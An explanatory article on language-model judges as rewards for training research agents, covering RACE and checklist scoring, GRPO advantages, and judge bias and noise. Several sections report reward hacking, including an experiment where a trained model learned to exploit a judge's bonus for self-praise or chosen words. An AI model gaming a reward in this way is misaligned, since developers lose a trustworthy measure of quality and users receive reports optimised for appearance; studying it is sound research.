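# Language models as judges of research reports: reliability, biases and failures as a training reward

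## What is a research report reward, and why does a language model supply it?

A research report reward is a score for a long, cited report written by a research agent. A research agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that searches the web many times and writes up what it finds. Training uses the score to make the agent write more reports like the high-scoring ones and fewer like the low-scoring ones. These reports have no answer key, and people cannot read them fast enough to grade them all during training, so developers use a second language model to grade them.

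### What a research agent writes

*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides a research agent's loop into four parts: splitting the question into smaller queries, gathering and filtering evidence, keeping a working memory of findings, and writing an answer that names its sources. A search agent does some of this, but its job ends once it has found a fact. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the main difficulty for a research agent is reconciling sources and organising the material into a consistent whole.

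*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 research agents on 144 questions. In one question, the user wants to understand the career of Lew Grade, a British television mogul who moved into big-budget film in the 1970s. The user asks why Grade's instincts and financing produced both hits and costly failures, how he worked with directors, and how he lost control of his own company by overreaching. The user adds that a list of his projects would not be enough.

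The agents' answers to such questions range in mean length from 630 to 8,987 words, depending on the system. Claude Opus 5, which scored highest, averaged 5,273. The amount of research behind a report also varies. Seven models that Huang and colleagues ran with identical tools made 10 to 12 searches per report, opened 9 to 30 pages and included 8 to 20 valid citations. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), a Claude agent made 53 searches and 50 page reads per report, while a Gemini agent made 13 searches and 5 page reads. The reports in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026), which were 1,500 to 4,000 words each, typically had more than 70 citations.

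### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores for its answers. The model, called the policy, writes several answers to a question, and each answer gets a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then makes a small change to the model's parameters, called an update, that makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats over thousands of steps. Nobody shows the policy a correct answer, so everything it learns about quality at this stage comes from the reward.

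The reward is easy to supply for mathematics. A few lines of code compare the model's final number with the known answer and return 1 or 0. Programming tasks come with tests, and short factual questions have a name or a date to match. Researchers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, partly because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than another model's score.

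Exact matching doesn't work for grading reports, because two excellent accounts of Lew Grade's career might not share a sentence. Older metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer have a milder form of the same problem, since a good text gets a lower score when its wording differs from the reference. In *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 expert-written research tasks, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider it almost impossible to establish a standard answer to a complex research question.

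One way around the problem is to train the agent on short, checkable questions and hope that the skill carries over to reports. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) note in *DR Tulu* that most open research agents were trained this way. The results have been uneven. WebThinker, a 32-billion-parameter model, answered questions about the scientific literature in about 90 tokens (word fragments) on average, or roughly a paragraph. Tongyi DeepResearch did much better, averaging 50.0 across four long-form benchmarks, but the model that Shao and colleagues trained directly on long answers averaged 63.7. Training on short questions therefore teaches something useful, probably how to search, but gives the agent no practice in writing at length.

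Human experts are the other obvious source of a reward, but they would take too long. Du and colleagues estimate that a PhD-level evaluator needs 30 to 60 minutes to read one report carefully, and they used only three experts for each of 200 reports. Shao and colleagues' training run went through roughly 9,000 questions 6.8 times, or about 61,000 visits to a question, with several answers on each visit. Even two answers per visit would require about 122,000 grades. At half an hour each, experts would have needed some 61,000 hours, or around thirty working years, for a run that took 25 days. The answers were shorter than many commercial reports, so half an hour may be too high, but even a fifth of that time would add up to about six working years. The grading model in *DeepResearch Bench* costs $0.13 per query, so 122,000 grades would cost about $16,000.

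### Four dimensions of a good report

Someone has to define what makes a report good before a model can grade it. Many developers use the four dimensions from Du and colleagues, sometimes under slightly different names. The right-hand column below applies them to the Lew Grade question.

| Dimension | What it rewards | How a report on Lew Grade could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Covering the key areas without leaving out important parts | It stops before the takeover of his company |
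| Insight, or depth | Analysing causes, impacts and trends | It gives dates and budgets but no reason why the films lost money |
| Instruction-following | Keeping to the topic and answering what the user asked | It lists his projects, which the user said would not do |
| Readability | Clear structure and fluent language | It buries the argument in long, unsorted paragraphs |

A report can do well on one dimension and badly on another. Huang and colleagues scored two answers to the Lew Grade question for breadth, meaning how many of the main lines of inquiry a report covers, and for depth, meaning how far it follows a chain of connected facts. Grok 4.5 got 54 for breadth and 30 for depth, while Perplexity's agent got 27 and 55. Their combined scores were nearly equal, at 40 and 39. Depth here counts linked facts, so it is only a rough measure of insight. Averages over many tasks show the same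 split. In *DeepResearch Bench*, where a score of 50 matches a strong reference report, GPT-4.1-mini with web search averaged 39 for readability and 21 for insight.

A reward has to reduce all of this to one number. The policy that produced the broad report would get almost the same signal as the policy that produced the deep one, and neither signal would indicate what to fix.

None of the four dimensions measures whether the report is true. Du and colleagues check citations with a separate procedure. A developer who trains on the four dimensions alone leaves accuracy out of the reward, except where the grader happens to detect an error.

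### Judges and rubrics

A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare texts. A training judge is a judge whose grades serve as the reward.

A language model can judge reports in two basic ways. In pointwise scoring, it sees one report and grades it on an absolute scale, such as 1 to 10. In comparative judging, it sees two or more reports and picks the better one or ranks them. Pointwise scoring takes little compute and yields a number directly, but the grades bunch together. In early trials, Du and colleagues found that models gave uniformly high scores to reports in isolation, which hid real differences. Comparison reveals those differences, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Sixteen reports on one question make 120 pairs. To reduce the number, some methods compare every report with the same fixed reference report.

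Either way, a rubric specifies what the judge should look for. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which a grader can check independently. A rubric may be the same for every question or specific to one. A rubric for the Lew Grade question might include the criterion "explains how Grade lost control of his company", which the judge marks yes or no.

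The specificity of a criterion matters a good deal. Shao and colleagues contrast a criterion that a response "should discuss benchmarks" with one that names the benchmarks. A model can satisfy the vague criterion with a passing remark or an invented fact.

To get from marks to a reward, the simplest method is a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

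$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $x$ is the question, $\hat{y}$ the answer, $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Take three criteria: an essential one with weight 1.0, an important one with 0.7 and an optional one with 0.3. An answer that meets the essential and the optional criterion earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. If there is just one criterion, and it reads "matches the known answer", the formula turns back into the 1-or-0 reward used in mathematics. On paper, then, checkable tasks are a special case of rubric grading. What changes in practice is that a model's reading of the text replaces a comparison that a few lines of code can make.

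The trained reward model is an older alternative to the prompted judge. It is a network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number, with no written criteria or explanation. Developers train it on large sets of answer pairs in which people or other models have marked the better answer. To change what it rewards, they have to collect new pairs and train it again, whereas a prompted judge needs only a new prompt.

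On research reports, the prompted judges also seem to be more accurate. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on 160 pairs of reports of similar length. Seven general-purpose language models with a judging prompt picked the better report 75 to 92% of the time, while nine trained reward models did so 39 to 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Size or general ability matters too, since Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging, scored 50%. However, the "better" labels came from other prompted judges working with detailed rubrics, and human checkers threw out only the cases where they disagreed completely. Some of the prompted judges' lead may therefore reflect agreement among similar graders, though this is unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap.

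### Where the idea came from

AI feedback entered training through safety work. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, developers wrote a list of principles and had a language model judge answers against them, instead of collecting new human labels each time the principles changed. Wolfe treats such a list as essentially a safety rubric, and the method as a forerunner of rubric rewards.

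Using language models to judge chatbots became much more common the following year. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared models' verdicts on chat answers with those of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. Strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. This result did a lot to gain acceptance for model judging, but it concerned chat answers, which are much quicker to read than a 5,000-word report with 70 citations.

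By early 2025, at least one commercial research agent had been trained partly with rubric grading. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the agent on both tasks with known answers and open-ended tasks with rubrics, and a reasoning model graded the responses to both. The card gives no details of the rubrics.

Gunjal and colleagues published a complete training method that July. For each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, working from a reference answer. The policy then wrote 16 answers per prompt, a small judge graded them against the rubric, and the training algorithm used the grades to update the policy. Compared with a judge that gave only a 1-to-10 grade, the best version improved results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on a multiple-choice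 science exam. The smaller gain is more convincing because the exam has an answer key, whereas the model that supplied the reward also graded HealthBench. The answers were of modest length and written without web search. In November 2025 Shao and colleagues extended the approach to cited, long-form research with *DR Tulu*, by their account the first open model trained directly on such tasks.

### Ranking systems and steering training

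People use judges to rank finished systems, as a benchmark does, and to steer a policy during training. A judge can be good enough for ranking and still fall well short of what training requires.

Du and colleagues found that their judge matched human experts more closely on average scores than on individual reports. They compared the judge with the experts on 50 tasks and four research agents. The agents' average scores from the judge and from the experts correlated at 99.5%, while the judge preferred the same report in a pair as the experts 71% of the time. The experts agreed with one another on 68% of pairs, so choosing between two reports is hard for people too. A judge with a bare prompt and no rubric did almost as well on the averages, at 98.9%, but only a little better than chance on the pairs, at 59%. Correlation across four agents is not a demanding test, but the pattern makes sense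 because errors on individual reports largely cancel when fifty of them are averaged.

In training, each individual grade feeds into an update within minutes, mistakes included. Random mistakes slow learning but partly average out over many steps, while consistent ones do not. If a judge slightly favours confident prose, every update pushes the policy a little further towards it. The policy will also drift towards whatever else raises the grade, whether or not the higher grade is deserved, a problem known as reward hacking. On a benchmark, the judge's errors don't change the finished reports. Training probably also requires finer distinctions, since the competing reports all come from one policy and tend to resemble each other more than reports from four different companies do.

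Cost also tends to make the judge worse in training than in benchmarks. The best judge available is affordable for a benchmark with 100 tasks, but a training run needs hundreds of thousands of grades and usually uses a smaller model. Shao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, and they switched off the citation-checking part of the reward after 650 of 1,900 steps because it had stopped adding to performance and the extra calls to the judge were slowing training dramatically.

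## How does a judge turn a report into a score?

Most methods for scoring research reports use one of two designs. For a relative score, the judge grades the report alongside a fixed reference report, and the score is the report's share of their combined points. A checklist score is the number of required items the report contains. *DeepResearch Bench* uses a relative score called RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation), while several other benchmarks use checklists.

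### RACE step by step

RACE first has a model delete the report's links, citation marks and reference list because, according to Du and colleagues, complicated citation formats can disturb the judge's scoring. The judge therefore never sees which sources the report cites for a claim.

Next, the judge reads the question by itself and divides a total weight of 1 among the four dimensions. It does this several times, and RACE takes the average. If $w_d^{(j)}$ is the weight that dimension $d$ gets in trial $j$ out of $T$, the final weight is

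$$W_d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_d^{(j)}$$

The prompt includes a sample answer that assigns weights for a question about whether to invest in electric-car charging stations in the suburbs. Insight gets the largest weight, 0.35, because the question calls for a judgment about feasibility. Comprehensiveness gets 0.30, instruction-following 0.20 and readability 0.15.

The judge then writes criteria for each dimension, specific to the question, with weights that add up to 1 within the dimension. Another sample in the prompt concerns the effect of remote work on commercial property in large American cities. Its comprehensiveness criteria include coverage of offices, shops and industrial buildings (weight 0.20) and of how the effect differs between cities (0.15). *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark with expert-written checklists, counts about 25 criteria per question in *DeepResearch Bench*.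 The criteria and weights stay fixed from then on, so the judge scores every agent's report on a question against the same list.

The judge now sees a report for the first time. It gets the question, the report under evaluation (the target), the reference report and the full list of criteria. For each criterion, it writes a short comparison and scores each report from 0 to 10, where 4 to 6 means average and 8 to 10 means excellent.

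The rest is arithmetic. Let $s_{d,k}(R)$ be the score of report $R$ on criterion $k$ of dimension $d$, and $w_{d,k}$ the weight of that criterion. The weighted total for a report is

$$S(R)=\sum_{d} W_d \sum_{k} w_{d,k}\, s_{d,k}(R)$$

and the final score is the target's share of the two totals:

$$S_{\text{final}}=\frac{S(\text{target})}{S(\text{target})+S(\text{reference})}$$

Benchmarks multiply this by 100, so 50 means the target scored the same as the reference. The following invented example uses the weights from the charging-station question.

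| Dimension | Weight | Target | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 7.925 | 7.85 |

The final score is 7.925 / (7.925 + 7.85), or 0.502. The target scores slightly higher than the reference on breadth and slightly lower on insight, and these differences nearly cancel out.

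### What the ratio does to a reward

Suppose the policy improves its analysis and the target's insight score rises from 7 to 8. This is a substantial gain on the most heavily weighted dimension, but it raises the final score only from 0.502 to 0.513. A perfect report, with 10 on everything, would get 0.560. With 25 equally weighted criteria, one extra point on one criterion adds only about 0.001.

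Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences rather than absolute scores. They liken scores of 45 and 50 to human scores of 90 and 100. The gap is wider in the judge's own points, because a score of 45 means the target earned only 82% as many points as the reference.

A narrow scale mostly affects presentation in a benchmark, but it matters more in a reward. The ratio would at least keep reports in the right order if the reference's total never changed, but the judge regrades the reference with every target, and that total can vary. In the example above, if the judge gives the reference 7.6 on a second reading instead of 7.85, the same target scores 0.510. That increase is three quarters of the reward the policy would get for a full point of insight, even though the report is unchanged.

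Some training algorithms rescale the rewards within a group of answers, which makes small differences count again but magnifies the judge's noise by the same factor. The narrow range of RACE scores also causes trouble when a developer adds them to another reward, such as the share of citations that check out. If that reward ranges over most of the interval from 0 to 1, it will outweigh RACE differences of one or two hundredths unless the developer adjusts the weights.

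### Old references and new judges

RACE uses a reference because judges in early trials were too generous without one. When Du and colleagues removed the reference, the judge's agreement with experts on pairs of reports fell from 71% to 67%, but removing all the weights made almost no difference.

The references came from reports by the April 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent. That agent's entry in the benchmark scored 48.88, about what one would expect from a system compared with itself.

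Newer agents score well above these references. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a September 2026 test by the LongCat team at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, with GPT-5.5 as the judge and the April 2025 references unchanged. LongCat's research agent scored 55.25, ChatGPT's agent 54.95, Claude's 53.43 and OpenAI's 2025 agent 47.84. These scores mean that the judge gave OpenAI's 2025 agent about 92% of the reference's total points and ChatGPT's newer agent about 122%.

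This leaves the best reports little room to raise their scores. The top entry on the official leaderboard that September had 55.99. No criterion can earn more than 10, so a score that high implies that the judge gave the references no more than about 7.9 on average. If they averaged 7.9, the top entry was already close to the maximum score. If they averaged 7, a perfect report would score 58.8. Each extra point from the judge also adds less to the score as reports improve. Against a reference at 7.5, going from 7 to 8 adds 3.3 points out of 100, while going from 9 to 10 adds 2.6.

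An outdated reference probably also brings back the problem it was meant to solve, because a judge has less reason to look for faults in a good report when the reference is clearly weaker. On questions about recent developments, a 2026 report may score higher simply because it covers events after April 2025. Stronger references would fix this, but all the old scores would have to be recalculated.

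The judge has also changed. Google announced that it would withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026, so in May Du and colleagues made GPT-5.5 the official judge, after it matched expert preferences slightly more often than two other candidates. They decided to keep the two judges' scores on separate leaderboards during the changeover. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, reports RACE scores from a third judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

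The four research agents from the original paper now have scores from both official judges.

| Agent (2025 version) | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 48.88 | 49.98 | +1.10 |
| OpenAI | 46.98 | 47.84 | +0.86 |
| Perplexity | 42.25 | 43.05 | +0.80 |
| Grok | 40.24 | 41.22 | +0.98 |

The order is the same, and every score rises by about a point. The ratio partly explains this stability, because the final score doesn't change if a lenient judge raises the target's total and the reference's total by the same factor.

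Still, a one-point shift is more than three times LongCat's 0.30-point lead over ChatGPT. Subtracting a point from every new score wouldn't fully correct for this, because the gap between Gemini and Perplexity also changed by 0.30. RACE scores from different judges can therefore distinguish a 55 from a 47, but they can't reliably rank systems with close scores. Scores on individual dimensions are even less stable. Grok's insight score rose by 2.75 with the new judge, while its instruction-following score fell by 1.68. Some of these changes may come from the benchmark's new code for cleaning reports, which was introduced with the new judge.

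### Weighted checklists

A checklist is a rubric of yes-or-no items, and it needs no reference report. Items with positive weights describe things the report should do, and items with negative weights describe faults. *ResearchRubrics* computes the score as

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, c_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ and $c_i$ are the weight and the mark of item $i$, as in the rubric reward of Gunjal and colleagues. The denominator contains only the positive weights, so a report that does everything right and has none of the faults scores exactly 1.

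A small checklist for the Lew Grade question might have four items:

| Item | Weight | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how Grade lost control of his company | +3 | yes |
| Gives a reason why some of his films lost money | +2 | no |
| Describes how he worked with at least one director | +1 | yes |
| Spends much of its length listing his projects | −2 | yes |

The report scores (3 + 1 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Cutting the list of projects would raise the score to 0.67, and so would keeping the list and explaining the losses. A report with only the fault would score −0.33.

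Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ResearcherBench*, use only positive weights and call the resulting average a coverage score. Their 65 questions come from laboratory discussions, interviews with AI researchers and scientific forums. For each question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted key insights from the original discussion and related literature, and experts checked them and added any that were missing. One researcher then turned the insights into weighted items, and another reviewed the items. The 931 items have weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). OpenAI's research agent scored 0.703 and Gemini's scored 0.693.

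*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses far more items, with 9,430 for 132 questions, or about 71 per question. The items come from investigative articles by experts. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, a model extracted and checked the items, people revised them, and experts spent more than 400 hours on review. The items cover information recall, analysis and presentation. An item passes only if the report contains the required fact or inference and any required numbers match. If the supporting sentence cites the expert article behind the checklist, the item scores −1, presumably because the agent could have copied the answer from it.

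Changing the judge can affect a checklist score much more than a RACE score, because a checklist has no reference report to offset the judge's strictness. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based grading, applied the *ResearcherBench* items with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. OpenAI's agent got 0.620 from one and 0.771 from the other, a difference of 15 points on a 100-point scale. Both judges also ranked the Gemini agent above OpenAI's, whereas the original judge, o3-mini, had put OpenAI's ahead by 0.01.

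### Granularity and cost

The more criteria a judge uses, the fewer points each one is worth on average. The table shows this average on a 100-point scale. It includes *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional tasks with 4,014 expert-written items.

| Method | Who writes the criteria | Criteria per question | Value of an average criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | The judge | 25 | about 1.3 points for going from 0 to 10 |
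| Xu and colleagues | Experts, with a model's help | 14 | 7 points |
| *LifeSearch* | Experts | 20 | 5 points |
| *ResearchRubrics* | Experts | 26 | about 4 points |
| Li and colleagues | A model, with expert revision | 71 | 1.4 points |

To test judges, Liu and colleagues assembled pairs of reports of similar quality, discarding pairs whose scores were too far apart. They set the limit at 10 points for RACE but needed 30 for *ResearcherBench*, where one or two items can create a large difference in score.

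When a checklist is used as a reward, two reports that satisfy the same items get the same score even if one is much better, so the policy learns nothing from the difference. RACE rarely produces ties, but many of the small differences between its scores will be noise. Longer checklists produce fewer ties, and automation can make them very long. Huang and colleagues generated 44,102 items for 144 questions, about 306 each, by turning relations between Wikipedia topics into criteria.

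Grading with a checklist costs about as much as grading with RACE. Xu and colleagues paid $0.13 per evaluation with o3-mini, which matches the cost of a RACE grade. But checklists take far more work to prepare. *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours of human labour for 101 prompts, or about 28 hours each, and expert review for *DeepResearch Bench II* took about 3 hours per question. At these rates, preparing checklists for all the questions in the *DR Tulu* training run would take between 27,000 and 250,000 hours. RACE needs only a reference report and a few more calls to the judge, so it is much easier to extend to new questions.

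The drawback of model-written criteria is that the model grading the report has also decided what to grade. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert report-writing, criticises such criteria because they leave it unclear how closely the score follows expert standards. It instead uses a single rubric, based on professional reporting guidelines, for every task. Xu and colleagues also argue that models can't reliably write criteria for questions at the edge of a field. But when Du and colleagues replaced RACE's question-specific criteria with a general list, agreement with experts fell by three percentage points.

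### What the scores leave out

A RACE score does not measure absolute quality. If the target and the reference share a mistake, the target can still get 50. A serious error also has little effect on the score. If a report invents the key figure for one of 25 equally weighted criteria, and the judge notices and lowers that criterion from 8 to 0, the final score drops by about one point out of 100. In the Lew Grade checklist, one fault lowered the score by 33 points.

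Checklists don't record how well a report does something. A passing sentence about the takeover of Grade's company could earn the same 3 points as two careful pages. Some graders allow partial credit to reduce this problem. For instance, *Dr.Credit* scores one of its test sets on five levels from 0 to 1.

A good answer that the checklist's writers didn't expect may get no credit. *LifeSearch* tries to prevent this through the wording of its checklist items. When a user asks for a recommendation, the items test whether the report compares the options in depth and meets the user's constraints, so several different recommendations can pass. Items about specific examples are optional unless the user asked for those examples. Even so, about 40% of the items specify a number, an event or a named document.

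Both designs also add up the scores for their parts, so a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. Huang and colleagues reduce this effect by taking the geometric mean of breadth and depth (the square root of their product). A report that scores 80 on one and 20 on the other gets 40, whereas a plain average would give 50.

In practice the two designs can rank agents very differently. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), a team at OPPO rewrote the *DeepResearch Bench* questions in more detail and scored 13 entries with both RACE and a checklist. Gemini came first on RACE and fourth on the checklist. Tongyi DeepResearch came last on RACE, with 30.06, but second on the checklist, passing 67.54% of the items. The checklist was coarse, with about four items per question, and its results were erratic. MiroFlow passed 72% of the items in English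 and 55% in Chinese, although its RACE scores in the two languages were within a point of each other. Some of the disagreement is therefore noise, but probably not all of it. Training on RACE would push a policy away from the kind of report that Tongyi writes, while training on the checklist might push it towards that kind.

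## How does the score change the model being trained?

Training compares each report's score with the scores of the policy's other reports on the same question. A score of 0.7 therefore counts in a report's favour if the others got 0.6, and against it if they got 0.8.

### From scores to advantages

Developers of research agents commonly use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. To train on the Lew Grade question, the policy might make eight separate attempts. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. One may start with biographies of Grade and another with box-office figures. The judge scores the eight reports, and GRPO converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$:

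$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Here $G$ is the number of reports in the group, $\mu$ is their mean score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

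Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the advantages in each group a root-mean-square size of exactly 1, unless all the scores are equal. The narrow range of RACE scores therefore doesn't make the advantages smaller. A group with scores from 0.50 to 0.52 produces advantages as large as a group with scores from 0.3 to 0.7.

The update then moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ roughly in this direction:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

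In this formula, $n_i$ is the number of tokens the policy wrote in attempt $i$, $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$ is the probability it gave to the $t$-th token, and $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that raises this probability. The update makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalises drift from an earlier version of the model.

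### One score for a whole research process

The judge usually reads only the finished report, but the advantage applies to everything the policy wrote, including its reasoning and search queries. Shao and colleagues exclude the text that search tools return from the update, because the policy didn't write it. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one model plans the searches, keeps the notes and writes the report under different prompts, and the report's score trains it in all of these roles. The strongest agent in that paper made 39 tool calls per question.

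Much of the credit therefore goes to steps that didn't help. Suppose one attempt at the Lew Grade question finds an excellent biography on its third search and wastes the next seven on film listings. If the report scores above average, the update makes all ten searches more likely. *GEAR* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes this uniform credit as a source of noise in long tasks. The noise partly averages out over many attempts, because wasted searches occur in good and bad attempts alike, while the useful search occurs mostly in good ones. Longer processes need more attempts for this to happen.

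Some methods assign credit to individual parts of an attempt. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version where a reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end after it. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) computes separate advantages for adding, dropping and linking pieces of evidence, so training can discourage a bad addition and encourage a useful deletion in the same attempt. These methods need a way to score intermediate steps, which is much harder for an open-ended report than for a question with a known answer.

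The update formula also treats long and short attempts differently, even if the judge doesn't. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that dividing by an attempt's length, $n_i$, weakens the update for each token of a long answer. Two attempts with an advantage of −1 and lengths of 3,000 and 6,000 tokens get penalties of 1/3,000 and 1/6,000 per token. The policy therefore learns to prefer longer answers among bad ones and shorter answers among good ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that these two effects roughly balance in GRPO. Shao and colleagues avoid the problem with a loss that weights tokens equally.

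### Constant errors and errors linked to a feature

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The harm from a bias depends on whether the bias is the same for every report in a group.

If four reports on one question have true qualities of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66 and the judge scores them accurately, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the judge instead scores every report 0.10 too high, the mean also rises by 0.10 and the advantages don't change. The size of this error can vary between questions without affecting the advantages, because GRPO only compares reports on the same question.

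Suppose the judge adds a small bonus for every 1,000 words. The bonus sizes here are invented, but judges often favour longer text.

| True quality | Words | Advantage, accurate judge | Score, bonus of 0.02 | Score, bonus of 0.03 | Advantage, bonus of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6,000 | −1.34 | 0.72 | 0.78 | +1.34 |
| 0.62 | 5,000 | −0.45 | 0.72 | 0.77 | +0.45 |
| 0.64 | 4,000 | +0.45 | 0.72 | 0.76 | −0.45 |
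| 0.66 | 3,000 | +1.34 | 0.72 | 0.75 | −1.34 |

A bonus of 0.02 exactly cancels the differences in quality. All four reports score 0.72, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. A bonus of 0.03 reverses the ranking. The biased scores are only half as spread out as the true qualities, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the worst report as strongly as it would have pushed it towards the best one with an accurate judge.

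A bonus of 0.01 would do no harm in this group. It would halve the gaps between the scores but keep their order, and the division would then restore the advantages to their correct values. A bias is therefore most dangerous when the policy's reports are close in quality, because a bias too small to affect the comparison of a good report with a poor one can decide the order of similar reports. The judge with the 0.03 bonus overrates the best report by 0.09, so its absolute error on that report is smaller than that of the harmless judge, which adds 0.10 to every score.

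A bias linked to a feature also has no effect when all the reports share it. If the judge favours bullet points and all four reports use them equally, the bonus is another constant. An experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen surface feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers suspect that in the other two the feature was too rare for the model to discover during the run.

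A judge's leniency usually varies from answer to answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the weakest of five candidate judges wrongly passed 37% of the criteria on medical answers and wrongly failed only 1%. Only an answer that misses a criterion can gain from a wrong pass, so these errors narrow the score gap between complete and incomplete answers.

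### Random errors

A judge may also score the same report slightly differently on different readings. Suppose it has no bias, but its scores have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. It will then put the best of the four reports below the worst only about 2% of the time, but it will reverse the order of two neighbouring reports, which differ by 0.02, about 24% of the time.

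Over 100 groups, a consistent preference in the judge's scores pushes the policy in the same direction 100 times, while independent random errors add up to only about 10 times the size of a single error. Purely random scores should teach the policy nothing useful. When Shao and colleagues replaced their rubric scores with random ones as a check, the policy did worse than with the rubrics.

Noise dominates the scores when the reports are nearly equal in quality. If the true qualities are 0.630, 0.632, 0.634 and 0.636, and the random error is the same as before, the judge puts the best report below the worst 42% of the time. True quality now accounts for less than 2% of the variance in scores, compared with roughly 60% in the original group. The advantages are as large as before because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which now comes almost entirely from noise.

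Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this situation in training in *ArenaRL*. When they had a judge rescore the reports in one group many times, its scores for the same report varied about as much as its scores for different reports. They expect the problem to get worse as training succeeds, because a better policy writes more uniformly good reports and the judge scores them within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Noise that may matter little early in training can then account for most of the difference in scores.

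### Ties and saturated scores

When every report in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how often this happens when each answer is simply right or wrong. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is unanimous with probability

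$$p^{G}+(1-p)^{G}$$

Across 215,608 mathematics problems, an estimated 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The formula also applies to each yes-or-no criterion in a rubric. If 95% of the policy's reports meet a criterion, all eight reports in a group will meet it about two thirds of the time, and it will then add nothing to the advantages. The same is true of a criterion that only 5% of reports meet, because all eight will fail it about two thirds of the time. A developer may want to encourage an insight that rare, but the judge will have no example of it to reward in those groups.

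Judges can also give the same score to reports that differ in quality. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, two Qwen judges gave most solutions close to 10 out of 10, while two other judges used much more of the scale. Once a report has the maximum score, the judge can't reward further improvement. Even constant leniency becomes harmful when it pushes scores to the maximum. A judge that added 0.40 to the score of each of the four reports above, on a scale that ends at 1, would give all of them full marks.

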